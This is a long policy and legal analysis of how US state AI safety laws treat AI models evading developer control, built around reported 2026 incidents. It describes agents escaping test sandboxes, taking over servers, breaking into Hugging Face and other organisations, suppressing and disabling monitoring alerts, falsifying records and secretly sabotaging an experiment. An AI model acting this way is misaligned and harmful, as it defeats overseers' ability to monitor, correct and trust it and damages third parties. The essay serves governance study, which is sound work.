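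The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The evidence did not have to come from deception, and events during evaluations were not excluded. About 700 agents attacking an outside company would surely have met this requirement.

The most interesting difference is timing. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over the package server as administrators, which was arguably both a failure of controls and evidence of increased risk. If so, New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. New York's officials could not have used a report to stop the tests, but they would have had a reason to ask questions before the break-in. OpenAI could reply that the people handling the outage did not yet understand the agents' messages to one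 another, so on 5 July they knew only of a security fault in a server.

Bores's argument has one gap, because the original RAISE Act covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale there, but the experimental model, which did most of the damage, was available only to a few OpenAI employees for research. If none of them used it in New York and none of the computers running it were there, the act would not have covered it.

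The amended RAISE Act has the same territorial limit. If another company's models did the same thing after the act takes effect in January, the company would face the argument about deception in both states and have only 72 hours to resolve it in New York.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack prompted other companies to review their own records. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved at the major AI companies. Several later disclosures raise questions that the Hugging Face case does not.

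Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the company's model, Claude, had not escaped from anything. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the internet connection open, and the organisations' names resembled the fictional ones in the instructions. Guru said the models believed they were still in an exercise.

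These were unsupervised cyberattacks, but it is doubtful that they were evasion. Claude had no barrier to get around, and it had some reason to believe it was attacking its assigned target. Its instructions falsely said that it had no internet access, but they did not order it to stay offline. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model. Anthropic would have had no duty to report even a death caused by that model, although it too carried out a real break-in.

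An earlier Anthropic case tests the requirement of deception. In April the company disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when a researcher received an email from the model. If the model broke a restriction to send the email, it evaded control, but the email also alerted its developer. An escape that the model reveals to its developer is not reportable unless it causes an injury.

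OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had shut down another model after the model escaped its sandbox. This happened during internal use rather than a test, so the evaluation exclusion could not have applied. OpenAI would have had to decide only whether the model had deceived it and whether the deception showed increased risk.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May, Mission Local reported. A takeover is a clearer cyberattack than copying files because it changes the victim's property or locks the owner out. But the public learned of it about four months after it happened, and the size of the harm would have made it reportable only if the owner had lost more than $1 billion.

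*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models later that month while it reviewed cases of agents exceeding their instructions on federal government websites. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", but that exclusion would not help a developer here, because the government owned the websites but did not carry out the activity.

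Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real businesses, according to Snow. Ortutay's timeline includes incidents at Google as well.

The requirement of no meaningful supervision is hard to apply to a case from the year before. Guru told the hearing about a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, a campaign that Anthropic investigated in September 2025. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, but that percentage alone doesn't establish whether people's part was meaningful. The autonomous-crime clause would not apply if they approved each break-in, even though the model typed nearly every command. It probably would apply if they only chose the targets beforehand and collected the files afterwards.

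## How companies and officials have used the clauses

Without help from any court, developers have had to decide what counts as "evading" control. Officials have relied on the control clauses much less than developers have. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, it based the case on far older laws.

### How developers interpret the evasion clause

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, repeats much of the statutory wording.

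OpenAI puts the evasion clause and most of the autonomous-crime clause under "loss of control", which it defines as risks from an "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI also uses the document containing this definition to comply with the EU's Code of Practice, which describes the risk in nearly the same way.

OpenAI's paraphrase replaces the legislatures' word "control" with "controls", which more naturally includes safeguards such as monitoring software or a blocked internet connection. OpenAI published this wording two months before its agents got around safeguards of that sort. A court need not accept a company's paraphrase, but OpenAI would now have trouble arguing that the agents evaded nothing.

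OpenAI departs from the statutory definition in other ways. It moved cyberattacks into a separate category, which it describes mainly as the risk of helping malicious people. The highest tier in that category, however, covers a model that runs its own campaigns without human intervention. OpenAI also gives the threshold for harm to people as more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. It does not present its list of harms as complete, but an employee who relied on the list might dismiss an accident that could seriously injure 200 people without killing anyone.

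To measure loss of control, OpenAI sorts models into tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex, multi-step tasks, but less well than an expert | It deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Carry out complex, sustained work about as well as an expert | It reliably evades detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
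| 3 | Beat the best experts at most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

These tiers measure how skilled and stealthy a model is, not whether it disobeys. A model of modest ability could openly ignore every command to stop and remain in tier 1, even though it would plainly be evading control. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

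Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of the twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model reaches the lower threshold if it understands its situation well enough and is stealthy enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model undermining human control. It reaches the higher one if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's reasoning.

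xAI chose a single number. Its threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A model that lied in 499 out of 1,000 trials would therefore have passed. The test also has little to do with evasion, since an honest model can refuse to shut down and a dishonest one can obey every command. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described this threshold before SB 53 took effect, and xAI was already planning to add to its framework.

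When it published its framework, Anthropic explained that it groups loss of control with "AI sabotage" and evaluates models against capability tiers. Sabotage is a useful addition because a model can ruin its developer's work without escaping, as one did in Lynch and colleagues' study when it secretly disabled an experiment. Such conduct fits the deception provision better than the evasion clause.

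Outside reviewers have given the whole field low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that most companies described open research directions instead of safeguards. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Half a year after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety. Its reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control.

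Vague thresholds weaken the law as well as the safeguards, because it is hard to prove that a company exceeded an "acceptable" level of risk if the company never defined that level.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a risk tier. The models' system cards, in which OpenAI publishes its test results, did not mention the tiers.

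OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. But according to the Midas Project, the framework does not assess loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI told the public about an ability directly relevant to the autonomous-crime clause but little that is relevant to the evasion clause.

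OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

The strength of that defence depends on what OpenAI promised. It never expressly promised to publish a tier for every model, and it committed to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI was firmer elsewhere in its framework, where it wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that every covered model undergoes tests before deployment to show whether it may have reached a new tier, and that the results go into the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

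These passages are a problem for OpenAI if its reports contain no assessment of loss of control. SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any assessment it made, and if it made none, it probably broke its own framework. OpenAI's best defense may be that it assessed part of the risk as AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework covers and which OpenAI treats as a source of loss of control. That would answer only part of the complaint, because a model can evade its developer's control without improving itself.

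OpenAI listed no safeguard that a model must have on reaching tier 2 or tier 3 for loss of control, so the missing tiers do not prove that it skipped any particular safeguard. Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the company promised only to tailor its measures to a model's capability and deployment.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards in question were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. That reply shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them, since a developer that drafts an unclear promise can later choose the reading that suits it. OpenAI would have a harder time making the same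 argument about safeguards for Astra, which it found can attack computer systems autonomously.

The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can enforce the law. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### Models below the computing threshold

A complaint under SB 53 also requires that the model be a frontier model, and many of the most capable models may not qualify. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed the recent growth in what models can do more to better algorithms than to greater computing power.

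Both states count later training as well as the original run. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. If an update then uses another 2 × 10^25, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the control clauses begin to apply, even if the update hardly changes the model's behaviour.

Two models built from the same original training run should each count all the computing used in that run. If Kaplan's figures follow this method, the clauses don't cover most of the year's Claude models. If the figures leave out computing used to train an earlier model that Anthropic then built on, some of those Claude models may be frontier models.

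It is less clear how to count a large model's computation when that model produces training data for a smaller one. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a small model on text written by a large model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The large model's training probably doesn't count towards the small model's total, because the small model is not a modified version of the large one.

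Kaplan's "most" implies that Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, which makes it a frontier developer. But the clauses apply model by model. In California the difference is as follows, assuming that each case meets the other conditions:

| Case | Model above 10^26 operations | Model below it |
|---|---|---|
| It could foreseeably evade control and kill 60 people | A catastrophic risk | Not a catastrophic risk |
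| It ignores a command to stop and injures one worker | Reportable | Not reportable |
| It forges logs to defeat its developer's monitoring | Reportable if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable |
| Its developer publicly understates the danger of an escape | May violate the ban on misleading statements | Outside that ban |
| An employee reports a catastrophic danger from it | Protected | Protected |

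The last row is the exception because California's whistleblower protections have no computing threshold. They could therefore protect an Anthropic employee who discloses a danger that SB 53 did not require Anthropic to assess.

Developers apply safety policies to models below the American threshold of 10^26 training operations. OpenAI's framework covers frontier models under SB 53 and models that pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, which presumes such risk above 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations should therefore go through OpenAI's assessment of loss of control. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on any legal computing threshold.

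Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its compliance framework covers "frontier models", while its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) may go further than the law and provides for risk reports and external review. Anthropic also says it publishes detailed system cards when it launches new models. Most Claude models are therefore unlikely to go untested just because they are below the threshold.

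California has much less power over these voluntary commitments. SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models, so a developer that broke a promise about a smaller model probably would not violate the act. The developer could also withdraw the promise without giving the state a reason. A false promise may still be a deceptive business practice under general consumer law, which has no computing threshold.

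### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta took that route on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One, the state's unfair competition law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly an activity that harms or endangers the community at large.

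Bonta did not make SB 53 a separate ground for the lawsuit, and neither the title page nor the introduction mentions it. The act could still be part of the case, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

The older laws are easier for Bonta to use because he does not have to prove how many operations OpenAI used to train its experimental model, or connect the attack to a possible disaster with more than 50 victims. They also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's main penalty section provides for civil penalties, whereas under the older laws Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

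#### Foreseeable conduct, not "rogue" AI

Bonta calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards for the tests and then ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

Unlike the autonomous-crime clause, which starts from the model's conduct, Bonta starts from the company's decisions. He therefore doesn't have to establish whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, or what the agents intended. The two approaches are compatible, since SB 53 also places its duties on the developer, but Bonta's is much simpler for a lawsuit over an event that has already happened.

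A ruling in his favour could still affect which risks developers treat as foreseeable under SB 53. If a court found that OpenAI should have expected an attack like this one, other developers would struggle to call a similar attack unforeseeable. They could still argue about its size, because foreseeing that agents might steal data from another company is different from foreseeing a billion dollars in damage.

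#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He describes some similar attacks in general terms, including intrusions into foreign government databases that hold health information. The introduction does not define "loss of control," so the total may include anything from a break-in at another company to an agent that briefly left its sandbox.

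Bonta calls these events "loss-of-control incidents", as most people would, but under SB 53 they are reportable as losses of control only if they killed or injured someone. The deception provision might cover some of those that didn't.

The lack of reports has made it harder for the state to investigate. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September as part of a wider investigation, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If SB 53 covered escapes that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to send the state at least a short description of each one within 15 days.

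Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to a deception incident than most of the year's events. The agents interfered with their own developer's monitoring, and if they did so during ordinary internal work, the evaluation exclusion would not apply. Suppressing an alert is easier to call deceptive than openly switching off a monitor, because it conceals something. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Any report it made to Cal OES would be confidential.

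#### How SB 53 could still enter the case

Two of Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

Bonta could use at least one sentence in OpenAI's framework. In a list of security measures, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning they cannot freely send data to outside networks. The agents reached the internet through a package server anyway, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI did not provide the protection it had described. OpenAI could answer that the restriction existed and the agents got around it, or that the sentence concerns untrustworthy staff, since it appears under "insider threats".

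OpenAI could also point to the limited scope of its promises. It applies its risk assessments to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The experimental model behind most of the July attack was internal. Its agents could fairly be said to have circumvented oversight, but because the promise covers only "some cases", OpenAI could argue that it never promised to assess that model.

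#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, though Bonta claims it "continues to stonewall".

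Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but this is of limited help to OpenAI, because if everyone in the industry knew that agents could escape their tests, it is easier to show that OpenAI should have foreseen it. The company's conduct since July is the stronger part of his answer, because a judge deciding whether to order changes will want to know which ones OpenAI has already made.

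Other states have also turned to general law. A coalition of attorneys general asserted that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Most states have no equivalent of SB 53, so their officials had little choice but to use general law. California has SB 53, but Bonta still based his case on laws that don't depend on it.

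### What the agencies have published

Cal OES has opened its reporting portal but appears to have issued no guidance on what "evading control", "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" means. Its clearest public statement about the reporting duty remains its August statement that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold.

Lawyers have also tried to explain the clauses, not always accurately. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, describes a critical safety incident as model behaviour that "results in or materially risks" death or other serious consequences. A developer that followed the guide would report many near misses that SB 53 does not cover. Relying on Cal OES's comments might instead lead a developer to overlook the deception provision.

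On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer on how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks what they claim. It advises California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it counts the sorting of incident reports by urgency among the choices that will shape the system for years. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that automates AI research and build up the organisations that can evaluate models.

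The first part of that advice is the most urgent. Officials cannot sort reports that companies have no duty to send, and the most detailed public evidence about July came from METR and OpenAI. The report may have some influence at Cal OES, since Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined the agency. Other contributors have moved to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

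New York's new office appears to have published no rules or guidance on the control clauses either, but the state's law has not taken effect yet. The office could make rules that settle, for example, whether an agent that breaks out of a sandbox has evaded "control" if its developer can still switch it off.

Cal OES's first annual figures, due on 1 January 2027, may show whether any developer has reported a deception incident. They will not include escapes that developers judged unreportable, so a low total could mean either that few serious events occurred or that the definition excluded most of them.

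California's Department of Technology has the same deadline for its first yearly review of which models and developers the law covers. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, but Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to build Claude models had usually been too high. An official who relied on those estimates might think the law covered a model when it did not.

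The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. Its review does not have to cover the control clauses or the list of reportable incidents. If the legislature replaced the computing threshold with a test of what models can do, the law might cover every new Claude model, but Anthropic would still not have to report a model that openly copied itself to another company's server without hurting anyone.

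## Proposals to widen the clauses and the case against

Since the Hugging Face attack, people who want tougher rules have mostly asked for more reporting, outside checks and a way to shut models down. Few have asked legislators to rewrite the autonomous-crime clause or the evasion clause, and Illinois copied both into its own law.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. No other major AI company had yet called for changes to the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

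OpenAI wants the act to make developers monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. It means conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify, since the agents got past another company's security and copied private code. A duty to monitor would also fill a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report the incidents they discover but not to look for any.

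However, the wording leaves out much of what OpenAI's own agents did. It would not cover their takeover of the company's package server, because no third party was involved. It would cover their takeover of a German website only if they could also have compromised confidential information, because OpenAI joined the two conditions with "and". It would also leave out a model that openly copies its weights to a rented server, since the model bypasses nobody's security. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models circumventing a developer's internal controls. That proposal would cover the package server takeover, but it is meant to prevent such incidents and would not necessarily require developers to report them.

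Extending SB 53 to models in training would be a fairly small change, because the act already covers unreleased models. It could matter for a partly trained model, though. If a developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations and the model breaks into another company's network after 6 × 10^25, it may not yet count as a frontier model because it hasn't passed the 10^26 threshold.

### Regrets about SB 1047

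Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, now says that the people who called his warnings science fiction were wrong. He told Mission Local that Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's act, agreed. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent losses of control.

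SB 1047's reporting duty would have applied even if no one was injured, so the state would probably have received a report about July's attack. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue. An annual audit would have helped only if the auditor had examined how the company isolated its tests.

In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the risks behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, later told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal, and wants an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the incident.

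Newsom's spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". When Newsom signed the law, he pointed to the yearly recommendations that the Department of Technology must make (Governor of California, 2025). But those recommendations do not have to cover the control clauses or the list of incidents, so changing either will probably take a separate effort.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

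Newsom began that effort nine days after Mission Local's article appeared. His order of 18 September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported for CalMatters. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on at least four changes to state law:

- large frontier developers would have independent verification organisations (state-certified outside reviewers) working inside their labs;
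- these organisations would check the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- every frontier model would have a "kill switch", which an outside organisation would keep testing;
- the definition of a critical safety incident would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.

Only the last item would directly change the wording on control. It describes the new category by example, so a faithful draft would have to cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Anthropic denies that Claude escaped from anything in its three cases, so Newsom seems to count a model that attacks the wrong target as a "loss of control" even if it bypasses no barrier. The order leaves open whether the category should also include an escape that stays inside the developer's own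 network.

A kill switch mandate would require a developer to have a working way to stop a model, as well as to assess the risk that it evades control.

The agency's recommendations went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and keep verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In its summary, the governor's office did not list the incidents it wants to add.

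The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Neither control clause covers this if the developer approves of it.

If legislators defined an emergency by reusing the definition of catastrophic risk, the control clauses would help determine when California could shut down a company's model. A dispute about whether "control" includes a software limit now affects what a developer writes in its assessment, but under a shutdown power, officials might have to settle it within hours. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the Bureau of AI website for risk managers, warns that undefined triggers could leave companies exposed.

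Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He does not want AI companies to judge the safety of their own technology. Nobody appears to have introduced a bill by 5 December, and California's new legislative session does not open until 7 December. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. A special session could be faster because its laws take effect on the 91st day after it adjourns, while most other laws take effect the following January.

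### Near misses and smaller models

Researchers have proposed changing both what developers report and which models the duty covers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends adding near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Neither state law excludes any of those settings in general, so the second change would mainly remove or narrow the evaluation exclusion.

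Kara also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Developers would have to make plans to fix what went wrong, and regulators would check that they had. Kara notes that OpenAI notified the EU's authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that the EU does not require an independent investigation either.

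A longer list of incidents would still apply only to frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment in which a computer worm ran on AI models that anyone can download and changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If somebody released such a worm and it ran on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither state's incident list would apply, even if the worm injured people. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents. Developers would find it hard to report these incidents themselves, because a company that publishes a model usually cannot see what people do with their own copies.

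### Illinois keeps California's words

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law.

An engrossed Illinois bill repeats California's autonomous-crime clause, evasion clause and exclusions. An Illinois Senate amendment has the same two clauses and the same thresholds for casualties and property damage.

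DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed act, calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two states' but adds fraud to the list of crimes. Neither version of the bill mentions fraud separately, so this is probably a loose description of "theft by false pretense".

The same words may still produce different results in Illinois because its criminal law defines assault differently. Assault there means knowingly making someone reasonably fear a battery. Injuring the person is battery, which is not on the list. If a model pilots a ferry too fast through fog and seriously injures 60 passengers, its conduct could be reckless assault in New York but would probably not be any listed crime in Illinois. The difference disappears if courts give "assault" its everyday meaning.

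Illinois also kept the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before Pritzker signed it. Like New York, Illinois starts the reporting period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois differs mainly in requiring an outside audit. An auditor might discover that a model had openly copied itself, but the developer would not have to report it as an incident if no one was killed or injured.

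### The case for narrow clauses

The first argument for narrow clauses is that a developer has to know when its duty begins. Supporters of SB 53 promoted the bill on this point, and one statement of support, quoted in an analysis by the California Legislature, said that developers would report "certain, carefully defined critical safety incidents". An injury is a good trigger because an engineer and a judge will usually agree on whether a robot injured someone, but they might disagree on whether a model had left its developer's control.

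AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* argues that requiring transparency is the right way to start because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, says that regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, but delay may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

That is also the best argument for a broader list, because a law designed to gather evidence about loss of control works poorly if it excludes nearly every case. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. As far as anyone has disclosed, none of this information came from California's reporting system.

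Broad reporting could also bury serious events among trivial ones. Cal OES made a version of this argument against making every cybersecurity incident reportable. If one developer's agents perform 10 million tasks a day and disregard an instruction in one in 100,000, that is 100 cases a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would be minor, such as a summary that ran too long.

This is a strong objection to reporting every lapse, but a weaker one to reporting break-ins. The state's lawsuit mentions more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests, and a small office could read 80 short reports. Legislators could also set different deadlines for grave and minor events.

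Unclear terms also expose developers to penalties. Suppose a company decides that a model's brief escape from a sandbox was not a loss of control, and the Attorney General disagrees. In California the company could owe up to $1 million for failing to report it. The easiest way for developers to protect themselves is to report everything, which makes the first problem worse. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. However, a company might then report a reckless decision mainly to avoid punishment for it.

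Finally, general law already covers much harmful conduct. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without relying on SB 53, and the victim of a break-in can usually sue too. But general law mostly works after the damage is done, and the state has to know what happened. California's Attorney General is still trying to get details of the other incidents from OpenAI. A broader list would not solve this by itself. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify how the incidents must be investigated or what evidence developers must keep. This omission is serious when agents have falsified their own records.

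The federal government may reduce the need for state reports. In October a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It then appointed Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the reporting process. The announcement is not yet a binding rule, but if it leads to one at least roughly as strict as California's, Cal OES could let developers follow that rule instead. Copying today's state definitions into federal law is also risky, because Congress may be slow to correct them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards instead of only recommending new definitions.

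### Who gains from stricter rules

Some people are suspicious of OpenAI's change of position. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in Fortune that the request might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told the magazine that a company of OpenAI's size may be able to afford new safeguards that its rivals cannot. OpenAI says its new security measures have taken "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and delayed its research. It says it aims to raise standards across the industry.

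The suspicion is a stronger argument against compulsory monitoring than against a longer list of incidents. Monitoring every training run takes computing power and staff, whereas writing a short report about a break-in takes little of either. A legislature could limit the monitoring duty to large developers, but that would exempt smaller companies whose models are just as dangerous.

OpenAI may also have a national strategy in mind. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law that would adopt the rules of California, New York and Illinois and then override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that plan, whatever wording California chose could become the national rule, and California could no longer tighten it. A company that helped write that wording would gain more than it would from a change in one state. This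 is a reason to check which of OpenAI's own incidents its proposed wording leaves out, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

### Four changes tested on one fire

In a hypothetical case, a large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model with an electricity company. The model charges batteries at night, with nobody watching, in a depot beside a port. The electricity company has set a software limit that stops charging at 90%. To fill an order by morning, the model uses its normal password to raise the limit to 100%, and records the change openly in its log. A battery catches fire 20 metres from two guards. The sprinklers put out the fire after $200,000 of damage, and nobody is hurt. If the sprinklers had failed, the fire could have reached fuel tanks and destroyed $2 billion of property.

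The table is based on the stricter reading of "materialization", which requires the actual harm to pass the catastrophic threshold, and on the assumptions that the developer could have foreseen such a fire and that the risk was material.

| Wording | Must the developer report the fire? | Is the risk of a port fire catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| Present laws | No | Only if "control" includes the software limit |
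| No injury needed for a loss-of-control incident | Only if raising the limit was a loss of control | As now |
| Near misses added | Yes, on the same condition | As now |
| "Control" defined to include technical limits | No | Yes |
| Open list of crimes | No | Yes, if a person doing the same would have been reckless |

Removing the injury condition is the simplest change to draft. It would cover the fire, if the model's disregard for the limit counts as a loss of control, and the model that openly copies its weights to another server. But it would also cover many more incidents, because a model that ignores one command for ten seconds may be out of control for that time. Legislators could instead require death, injury or property damage, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 did. The $200,000 in property damage would then meet the harm condition, but the harmless copying would again be excluded.

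A near-miss rule would be more selective. It would count the fire, because two guards were close enough to be hurt, but not a chatbot that kept writing after an order to stop. But the developer would have to judge what might have happened. The developer could say that the sprinklers had never failed and that the guards were in no danger, and officials would have trouble proving otherwise without their own investigation.

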